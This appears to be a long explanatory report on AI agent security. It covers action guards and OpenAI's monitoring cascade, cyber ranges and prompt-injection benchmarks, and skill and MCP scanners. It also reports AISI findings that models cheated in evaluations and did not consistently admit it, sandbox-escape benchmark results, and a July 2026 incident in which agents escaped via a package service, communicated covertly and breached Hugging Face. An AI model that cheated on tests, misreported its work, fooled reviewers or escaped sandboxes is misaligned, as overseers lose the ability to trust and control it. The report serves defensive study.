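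To make the training data, the researchers took 733 recorded runs of a web agent on test websites, including a shop, a map service and a code-hosting site. GPT-4o proposed two or three policies for each run, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step, and people edited these down to 2,195. The researchers paired the policies with runs and labelled a sample by hand. Another model labelled the rest in the same style, and people reviewed the cases where its confidence was low. The final set has about 60,000 pairs, 42% of them violations.

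A guard that spots a violation only at the end of a run can't prevent it. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could predict violations from just the first one to five actions of the runs that contained them, out of an average of about nine. How early this is possible depends on the policy. If an agent starts filling in a form it must not submit, the guard has some evidence of what is coming, but an agent that will eventually overspend may begin exactly like one that won't. Because an early warning is partly a forecast, it is a better reason to look closer than to stop the run.

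### Guards at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code's gate is Auto-review, which the company released for Codex in April 2026. It uses the sandbox as its fixed rule. Actions inside the sandbox run freely, and when the agent wants to do something outside it, a second agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

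| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because the main agent is trained to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. According to OpenAI, it receives the planned action and recent context, and it can approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it. After a refusal, the user can also approve that exact action. OpenAI says the reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

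Auto-review depends heavily on where the sandbox boundary lies, because the reviewer never examines what happens inside it. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users to adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. For that risk they recommend additional methods, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

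Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its internal agents, but not in all of its tests. After the attack on Hugging Face, it required this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) extends the requirement to every use of Astra-class models with tools.

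OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the resulting system, in which checks that take few resources pass suspicious cases to checks that take more. The system starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Next come a reviewer model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

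NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds some detail. The probes are set to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they clear also goes to the reviewer, so that OpenAI can look for what the probes miss. Activity from the most advanced training runs and from Codex inside the company skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewer, which checks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate tests. It checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. The investigating agent can read the records of a whole run and write code to analyse them. OpenAI has separate investigators for security incidents, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and for alignment problems.

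### Delay, cost and the choice between blocking and logging

The agent has to wait each time a gate checks an action, so the gate's speed matters. Wen and colleagues measured an average of 22.5 milliseconds per decision for PolicyGuard-4B, compared with 305 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and about 1,240 for Claude Sonnet 4, which they reached over the internet. An agent might take hundreds of actions in a run, and 500 checks would add about 11 seconds with PolicyGuard-4B and about 10 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.

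Developers who want a larger model's judgement can reduce the delay by using it less often. Claude Code handles most actions with fixed rules instead of a model, and most of the rest need only the quick first pass. The careful second pass uses less computing than it might seem to, because only the final instruction differs and the system can reuse nearly all its earlier processing of the text. The checks still use some extra computing, but Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for it in August 2026, a week before it began making the gate their default.

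Reading everything an agent thinks and does costs more than checking only some of its actions. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, though the figure varies widely with the type of work. A laboratory may accept that cost for its riskiest models, while a firm whose agent sorts invoices may prefer to check only the actions that move money.

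Blocking makes the most sense for irreversible actions, such as sending out a secret or deleting a database without a backup. But it makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent try another approach after a block. If every false alarm ended the session, long tasks would often fail.

Logging lets the agent carry on while a slower and more thorough monitor examines the record. But the harm may already have happened by the time someone reads the alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection even if everyone follows the procedure.

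The company has reported faster responses than that. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used the same incident to improve its monitors, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. An incident in September is more informative. A model in training reached the live internet without permission, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way.

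Eighteen minutes is quick for a human response, but an agent can run many commands in that time. OpenAI is therefore building a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff do not respond quickly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The monitor would then be another kind of gate, and a false alarm could halt an expensive training run with nobody there to overrule it.

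## The case for testing agents in simulated environments

Sandboxes and guards take effect only once an agent is running, when a mistake can already do harm. Supporters of testing want to find the mistake earlier. Suppose a firm is about to let an agent read its mail and pay its invoices. Testers can first give the agent a copy of the mailbox, a pretend bank and an invoice containing planted instructions, then see whether it pays the wrong account. If it does, nobody loses money. The testers can reset everything and run the trial another hundred times, or repeat it after each update to the model.

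A simulated trial tests the model and its tools together. It also lets testers create rare but important situations, such as a task that keeps failing while a forbidden shortcut is available. A buyer can't learn how an agent behaves in those situations from its documentation. Some developers already make access depend on test results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

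### From hidden flags to whole networks

A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the agent passes if it returns the string. Grading is easy because a program only needs to compare two strings. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute was moving to larger tests. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly use Linux servers, and every machine can usually connect to every other, so the agent has little exploring to do. The tasks contain few false leads and rarely include anyone watching for intruders. Competitive players also publish their solutions to the public tasks, so a model may have been trained on the answers.

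In a cyber range, by contrast, firewalls separate the parts of the network, the machines run different operating systems, and something the agent finds in one place may only become useful in another. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Software that assembles ranges automatically tends to lose these connections, so people have to design the network as a whole. Ghanem described AISI's ranges as groups of virtual machines on dedicated physical servers, which gives the testers close control of the network and lets them install outdated, vulnerable software fairly safely.

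Designers can also score a range more finely by setting checkpoints along the route, so a run that stalls halfway still yields information. They can check for effects other than a captured flag, such as whether data left the network. Defenders can also use the records to learn what an agent's intrusion looks like from their side.

Good ranges are scarce. Ghanem suspects this is partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Ranges made for training people are easier to find, but they often steer the player towards a particular weakness, which removes much of the searching that a real intruder has to do.

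### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. For each model, AISI reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

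In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished the range.

Published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a press report on AISI's original test, gives 2 completions in 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 3 in 10. The second figure is preferable because it is later and comes directly from AISI, although AISI does not explain the change there. The difference hardly matters, because by a standard calculation 3 completions in 10 are compatible with a true completion rate of about 7% to 65%, and 2 in 10 with a rate of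 about 3% to 56%.

The same post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That alone would be weak evidence of improvement over 3 in 10. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed AISI's second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI points out that capabilities can jump between versions of one model, without a new release. A trial result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a buyer whose supplier updates the model has to ask for a new result.

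These results go beyond an earlier assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which stated that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Three completions in 10 is still not reliable, but an attacker may need only one success. Five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance, will produce at least one success about 83% of the time.

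On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. The network is also small, and the agent starts inside it. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This is a serious gap, since Ghanem said in his talk a year earlier that avoiding detection was probably the first skill he would want to check. AISI is now developing ranges with active defences.

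Irregular, a commercial evaluator, measures evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% on individual network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular judges that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If these results are typical, a test range without defenses omits many of the tasks that the newest models still often fail.

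### Simulated workplaces

Most firms worry instead about whether an agent will finish ordinary work and ignore instructions that an outsider has planted along the way. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) set the pattern for such tests. It gave agents 97 tasks involving simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and planted instructions in the data that the agents' tools returned. It scored whether the agent did the user's task and, separately, whether it did the attacker's. Both scores are necessary because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

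In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards body NIST, used AgentDojo to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but the best of the new attacks that the institute's testers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time. How well an agent resists a fixed set of attacks may therefore be very different from how well it resists an attacker who writes new ones for it.

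Developers have since moved towards attackers that adapt. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them, and it now uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. With Astra, the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about 1 attack in 480 succeeded, down from about 1 in 27. But OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so the result may partly reflect practice with that style of attack. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in testing, and OpenAI also ran a test with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems.

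A newer benchmark, *GuardianAgentBench*, runs 580 scenarios, covering six domains and five kinds of attack, on three software frameworks that companies use to build agents. The best combination of model and framework reached an overall accuracy of only 74.8. Stronger models tended to fail by not calling a tool that the task required, while weaker ones chose the wrong tools and called too many. Results worsened as the researchers added tools, and more steeply as tasks needed more turns. A short demonstration with three tools can therefore lead a buyer to greatly overestimate how well an agent will perform with thirty.

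Simulated workplaces can test safeguards as well as agents. *GuardianAgentBench* tested a guardrail that intervened while the agent was acting. The guardrail did better than safety instructions in the agent's prompt and raised false alarms in 0.5% of cases, but it corrected only 19.9% of failures.

A simulated workplace is most realistic when it copies a real one. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AISI reported in September 2026 that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right, since an agent may behave better in one kind of task and worse in another, but a reader who saw only one of them would misjudge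 whether Astra respects limits.

### What makes a trial valid

A task must be solvable in the way its designers intended, or evaluators can't infer anything about an agent's ability from its failure. After the faulty prompts of July 2026, AISI began adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable as intended. A simple check is to have a person solve the task first. AISI has timed human experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks, mainly to measure difficulty.

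A task can also be solvable and still not test what its name suggests. The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, a detail found only in the step-by-step record. AISI noted that this failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Success has to be unambiguous, too. A captured flag or a passed software test is hard to dispute, whereas a second model that grades written answers can make mistakes. Testers also have to decide which answer counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed models up to 999 submissions per run and gave credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, repeated submissions added 9.3 percentage points when the model received no feedback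 and 25.2 points when it learned after each submission whether it was right. Few employers can give an agent that kind of feedback, so the higher score would overstate its usefulness in most offices.

Even when an agent clearly succeeds at a test, it may have cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI examined tried this in some cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer or attacked systems that were not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor that counted the attempts may have missed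 some. At a rate of 10%, there is about a 65% chance of at least one attempt in ten runs.

When asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Testers often lack the time for such a review before a release. Irregular keeps the tasks in its *CyScenarioBench* private to guard against a related problem, answers leaking into training data, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are any good.

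Finally, testers have to state the token budget, because an agent that runs out of tokens looks the same in the results as one that could not do the task. AISI normally limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

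McFadyen and colleagues check whether a token budget was large enough by measuring how fast the score was still rising. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scored 57% at 50 million tokens and 60% at 100 million (invented figures) would still be gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. The researchers count a gain below 1 point as weak. By this measure, three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, so their scores are lower limits on what the models can do. The gain from a larger budget varies widely between tests. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, while nearly doubling an already large budget added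 0.3 points on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a trial meets all these conditions and the agent never fails. Let *p* be its true chance of failing on any one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

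(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 uses |
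|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (exact formula) | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 100 clean runs, the agent might still fail 300 times in 10,000 uses. Its true failure rate may be far lower, but 100 runs are too few to show that. Demonstrating a low failure rate takes many more runs. If each run used the full budget of The Last Ones, 30,000 runs would take 3 trillion tokens.

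The same arithmetic applies to claims that an agent cannot do something. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts, but a model that completes it 26% of the time would also fail all ten about one time in twenty. The step counts are better evidence than the completion counts that Opus 4.6 was weaker than Mythos Preview. A single completion is enough to show that a model can do the task, provided that the testers have ruled out a shortcut.

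In practice, a bound of 3/*n* is often too low, because it assumes that testers notice every failure and that the runs are independent. If testers catch only half the failures, the bound doubles, so 100 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. If the 100 runs are ten scenarios repeated ten times, and the agent behaves the same way each time, they provide only as much evidence as ten runs, and the bound rises to 26%.

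The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the test. An attacker will look for cases the testers left out, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in deployment.

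## The case for scanning agent components and sharing the results

A test result applies to one agent with one set of tools, so every firm has to run its own tests. But thousands of users may install identical copies of a skill or MCP server. If a service inspects a skill before publication and finds that it steals passwords, that one inspection protects everyone who would have installed it.

Sharing also makes thorough inspection affordable. ClawHub, the public skill registry for the agent OpenClaw, runs all its scanners on thousands of publishing events a day, which takes millions of tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Few users could pay for that much scanning themselves.

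Attackers tend to reuse their work, too. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found a publisher on ClawHub that had put identical malicious code into most of its skills. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi Security, another security company, linked 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found there in February 2026 to one campaign. Once inspectors recognise one such skill, the others are much easier to find. Finding them early matters because popular skills spread fast. Rotifer, which makes a scanner, claims that ClawHub's most-downloaded skill had about 311,000 downloads before the registry removed it.

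Scanning components and sharing the results also helps with honest mistakes. When someone finds a flaw in a software library, it can be recorded once on a shared list, and everyone whose components contain that library can check for it. A scanner's maker can also send one new rule to all its users. Tencent did this in March 2026 after an attack through LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many AI models, according to *AI-Infra-Guard*, the documentation for its open-source scanner.

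### How scanners inspect a component

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe how Tencent's security laboratory built AI-Infra-Guard. They argue that no single method can find every kind of fault, and that a scanner should use the cheapest method that produces adequate evidence. Scanners for agent components mostly use these five:

| Method | What it examines | Faults it can find | Main blind spot |
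|---|---|---|---|
| Version matching | The component's name and version | Flaws that someone has already reported | New flaws |
| Pattern rules | Text and bytes in the files | Malicious code that resembles known examples | Harm in an unfamiliar form |
| Data-flow tracing | The program code | Unsafe routes, such as from a stranger's input to a system command | Harmful instructions in plain language |
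| Running the component | Its behaviour in a sandbox | Harmful actions during the trial | Actions that the trial does not trigger |
| Language-model review | Descriptions, instructions and code | Content that does not fit the stated purpose | Whatever the model misjudges or nobody asks it about |

To match versions, AI-Infra-Guard identifies the software, extracts its version and compares it with a list of known flaws. If a flaw affects every version before 0.8.0, version 0.7.2 is a match. AI software often has irregular version numbers, so the scanner converts them to a comparable form before checking them. When it can identify the software but not the version, it reports every known flaw that might apply, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. A few of its rules test for a flaw directly, for example by checking whether outsiders can read a configuration file. Yang and colleagues rightly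 regard a match on such a rule as close to proof.

Pattern rules can catch malware that nobody has reported yet. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a study of malicious skills, describes YARA, a common tool that searches files for combinations of text and byte sequences. A YARA rule might flag any script that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Many legitimate installers do this too, so AI-Infra-Guard treats these matches as needing closer inspection.

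Data-flow tracing follows a value through a program. Suppose an MCP server accepts a file name over the network and, several functions later, inserts it unchecked into a system command. Each piece of code may look harmless, but together they let a stranger run commands on the server. AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model for this tracing. The model can open and search the project's files, and its instructions are to report only flaws that someone could exploit over the network. The method is particularly good at finding mistakes by well-meaning programmers.

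A scanner can also run the component and observe what happens. AI-Infra-Guard does this with live MCP servers, which it can test without seeing their code. It lists the server's tools, calls them with test inputs and examines the responses. Only the responses count as evidence, because the scanner wrote the inputs. For example, a request designed to extract a database proves something only if the server returns the database. AI-Infra-Guard doesn't run skills, however, and according to an audit page from ClawHub (2026), neither does ClawScan, the registry's own reviewer.

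For skills, a language model instead reads the whole package and judges whether its content fits its stated purpose. For example, reading a settings file that contains passwords fits a skill that manages configuration, but not one that resizes pictures. In *Introducing Mondoo AI Skills Check*, Münch describes how his company's free scanner checked a "business automation agent" that was described as helping with prospecting and email. The scanner found that the skill also sent emails without approval for each one, posted to social media on a schedule and stored details of past correspondence.

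The results of such a review depend heavily on the question the model is asked. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) reports that a model found instructions that weaken human oversight much more reliably when asked about oversight than when asked whether a skill was malicious. Yang and colleagues also report that language models tend to flag too much, so a large part of each of their prompts describes what the model should not report. An attacker may also have written the text under review to influence the model. AI-Infra-Guard separates that text from its own instructions and tells the model to treat it as data, but Tencent's team told Help Net Security that this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

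### Where scanning happens

A registry can scan each component when its author submits it, before anyone installs it. OpenClaw introduced this on ClawHub in February 2026, using VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. ClawHub packed each skill in a standard way and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the package changes. If VirusTotal had already analysed a package with that hash, ClawHub reused the result. Otherwise it uploaded the whole skill, and a language model at VirusTotal summarised what the code did. ClawHub approved benign skills, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

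ClawHub has since given VirusTotal a smaller role. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, VirusTotal, AI-Infra-Guard and NVIDIA's SkillSpector now supply findings to ClawScan, which weighs them alongside the skill's files and requested permissions. The results page gives the user a recommendation and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. In OpenClaw's example, a publishing skill that appears to do what it claims still gets a "Review" status and a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account.

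Companies can run their own registries. MCP Gateway Registry's *MCP Security Scanner* describes an open-source registry that scans new components with tools from Cisco. If a scan finds a serious problem, the registry lists the component but blocks agents from using it until an administrator has reviewed it. By default, the registry checks MCP servers with pattern rules only, and language-model review needs extra setup. A user who knows only that the company "scans" its servers could easily assume the default checks are more thorough than they are.

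The security company Tenable opened a registry for cybersecurity agents, the CyberAgents Exchange, in August 2026. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes a more thorough review, developed with OpenAI, that it expected to offer from September for selected high-risk submissions. Each review covers one snapshot of the code, and any material change requires a new review. An automated scan first looks for exposed personal data and planted instructions. One of OpenAI's models then examines the submission, and more specialised models are used for riskier code. If a model refuses to analyse something, Tenable treats the refusal as a reason to investigate further. Reviewers also install the component in an isolated environment, following only its published instructions, and compare its behaviour with its documentation. People review the submission as well. The design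 covers several of the blind spots in the table, but Tenable's description gives no error rates, so readers can't judge from it how well the review works.

Registry scans do not cover everything users install. *AgentTrap* (2026), a study of malicious skills, points out that people also get skills from GitHub, shared folders and copies of marketplaces. A scanner on the user's own machine can check these before installation. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, can check a single skill file or find all the skills and MCP servers already set up for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. But to find out what a local MCP server offers, Agent Scan has to start it, which runs the code the user wanted to check. The program therefore asks for consent first, and Snyk recommends running the scan inside a sandbox when the server is untrusted.

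Agent Scan can also run in the background on all of a company's machines at regular intervals and report to its security team. Snyk's company-wide service looks up each local server in a catalogue of Snyk's existing assessments instead of starting it, according to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*. This takes the idea of inspecting once for everyone furthest, but the service gives no assessment of servers missing from the catalogue, and Snyk says some still are.

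A scanner can also check services that are already running. AI-Infra-Guard takes a network address, identifies the AI software there and checks its version against a list of more than 1,600 known flaws. Such a scan can find an old model server that a team set up for a trial and then forgot, or one that anybody can use without a password.

### From submission to recall

Suppose a developer submits a skill called receipt-reader, which copies amounts from PDF receipts into a spreadsheet, to a registry that uses all five methods. Version matching finds no reported flaws in the skill's PDF library. A pattern rule flags an outgoing connection, but the developer describes the skill as looking up exchange rates, and in the sandbox it contacts only an exchange-rate service. The registry publishes version 1.0 and attaches the results to its hash, so users can check that they have the files the registry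 inspected. The registry could also sign the files so that users can confirm who vouched for them, as NVIDIA does for skills in its catalogue.

After 5,000 people have installed the skill, a researcher discovers that a specially prepared PDF can make the library run commands. She tells the library's maintainers privately so that they can write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. When the fix is ready, the flaw receives a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue that the whole industry uses, so researchers, registries and companies can be sure they mean the same flaw. A vendor's own issue code may not identify a particular flaw in a particular product. For example, Snyk's E004 covers prompt injection in any skill, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

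Scanners use CVE records to determine which software versions to look for. OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, for example, lists a severity score, the type of weakness, the organization that assigned the number and the affected software. Its version ranges contradict one another, so a scanner that relied on them could give the wrong result.

At its next daily scan, the registry finds the flawed library in receipt-reader and warns the developer, who is responsible for the fix. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* states that ClawHub does not patch other people's skills, and that anyone who finds a flaw in a skill's code should report it to the publisher. ClawHub can hide or revoke unsafe listings, but a non-malicious skill may stay flawed if its author has lost interest. In this case the developer releases version 1.1 with the repaired library, and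 the registry scans it and withdraws version 1.0.

Withdrawal prevents new installations, but the 5,000 existing copies still work. To find and replace its copies quickly, a company needs an inventory of installed skills. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* describes one that shows which skills are on each developer's machine and where they came from. Other users have to notice the withdrawal announcement. If receipt-reader had been malicious, deleting it might not have been enough. Unit 42 found that some of the early malicious skills on ClawHub made changes that remained after the skills were removed, so a recall may also involve searching machines and replacing passwords.

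CVE-2026-84809 is an example of shared naming. It identifies a flaw in AI-Infra-Guard, published in September 2026, that could cause the scanner to pass a malicious skill. ClawHub uses this scanner, so OpenClaw began rejecting the kind of submission the flaw affects and plans to continue until Tencent supplies a fix. A company that runs AI-Infra-Guard itself can look up the same number and take similar precautions.

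### What sharing costs

Users have to send information to the service. Agent Scan sends Snyk the user's skills, the names of agent applications, and the names and descriptions of tools, although Snyk says it does not store the contents or results of tool calls. Sending a public skill reveals little beyond who uses it. But a skill that a bank wrote for its payments staff could reveal how the bank's internal systems work, and a service that collects such details from many customers becomes an attractive target for attackers.

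A company can run AI-Infra-Guard on its own computers instead, but then it has to protect the scanner. Help Net Security reports that the open-source version has no login and holds the access keys for every model it evaluates. Tencent advises users to keep it off public networks. Some information may still leave the company, because the skill scanner checks suspicious download addresses and files with Tencent's cloud service.

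Sharing scan results also spreads their mistakes. If thousands of people install a skill because it passed one scan, a single miss exposes all of them, and a false alarm can cut an honest developer off from every user of the registry. OpenClaw lets developers request another scan or appeal, and it warns users that a clean result does not mean a skill is safe. ClawHub's three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, so the verdict can depend on which scanner is used. Münch gives good advice in recommending a second scan that the customer controls, though he is also promoting his own company's scanner. OpenClaw has published the scan results for 67,453 skill versions, so outside researchers can study where the scanners disagree, but they still have to inspect the skills themselves to learn which scanner was right.

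## Does the sandbox hold against the agent inside it?

The sandbox has to limit the damage from problems that scanners and test ranges miss. Engineers can test it by attempting actions it should block, but an agent that is good at finding software flaws may try something they never thought of.

### A sandbox inside a sandbox

AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether a model can break out of a container, which shares its host's kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test works. The testers hide a flag in the file system of a virtual machine, as in the capture-the-flag tasks described earlier, and run a container inside that machine. The model works in the container, where it can run any command and usually has administrator rights. The flag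 is outside the container, so a model that returns it must have escaped. An escaped model is still inside the virtual machine, which protects the testers' own computers.

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers added. Some weaknesses are careless settings, and others are documented flaws in the container software or the kernel. The researchers estimate that a specialist would need under ten minutes for the easiest tasks and up to two hours for the hardest. They ran a worked solution for each task to confirm that a model could complete it. During the test, the model is told that it is in a container and should try to get out, but not which weakness to look for. It attempts each task five times and succeeds only if it returns the exact flag. The test measures a model's ability to escape when asked, so it doesn't show whether a model would try without being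 asked.

The best models escaped in about half of their runs in the first results, and the best model in a later revision, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, escaped in 84%. It is unclear how much of this large rise came from a better model and how much from 40 times as many tokens, since the earlier models could use 2.5 million per run and the later ones 100 million. The best later models also escaped at least once in five attempts on every task, but that is an easier standard than the share of all runs, so comparing it with the first results overstates the improvement.

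In the original tests, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the overall success rate by a similar amount. Success against a single weakness may not follow this pattern, so Marchand and colleagues warn that a model that fails at one budget may still succeed at a larger one. Many of the early runs cost only about $1, so anyone who wants an agent to escape can afford to let it try repeatedly.

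A failed run doesn't always mean that the sandbox held, either. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of the failures that the researchers reviewed, GPT-5.2 had stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens. A developer who tested only with that model would have overestimated the containers' security. In all 14 of its unsuccessful runs, Mythos Preview damaged its own sandbox so badly that it could no longer run commands. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. But nobody was monitoring these runs, so the benchmark can't show how many of the successful escapes a security team would have caught.

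The scores are also weak evidence of how likely an agent is to escape a well-maintained sandbox, since a container with none of the 18 weaknesses might hold every time. The best evidence on that point emerged by accident during the benchmark's development, when models found four unplanned ways to the flag through details of the set-up that the researchers had overlooked. The researchers closed each one. If specialists building a test of containment overlooked four openings, a firm setting up its first sandbox will probably overlook some too. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary container isolation as insufficient by default, and they cite NCSC guidance that recommends a hypervisor as the minimum.

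### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents escaped from a sandbox that nobody had weakened on purpose. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never planned to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its products. Each agent had its own isolated environment, with no direct connection to the internet and no approved way to contact agents on other tasks. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the set-up "highly isolated".

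Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them reach one internal service, JFrog's Artifactory, which stores software packages and fetches new ones from public registries. Artifactory could therefore reach the internet, although the agents could not. OpenAI had also given many runs the same Artifactory credential.

Agents in training runs had begun misusing the service in the spring. On 12 May, one of them needed a missing file and left a note in the service asking other agents for it. The table lists what happened next, based on OpenAI's August technical report and the date of Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

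| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the package service. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with others | Failed to escalate the warning effectively |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network | Traced the scan to ExploitGym agents that were using the service to communicate and reach other machines, but let the run continue |
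| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaw it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out through another flaw in the service and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
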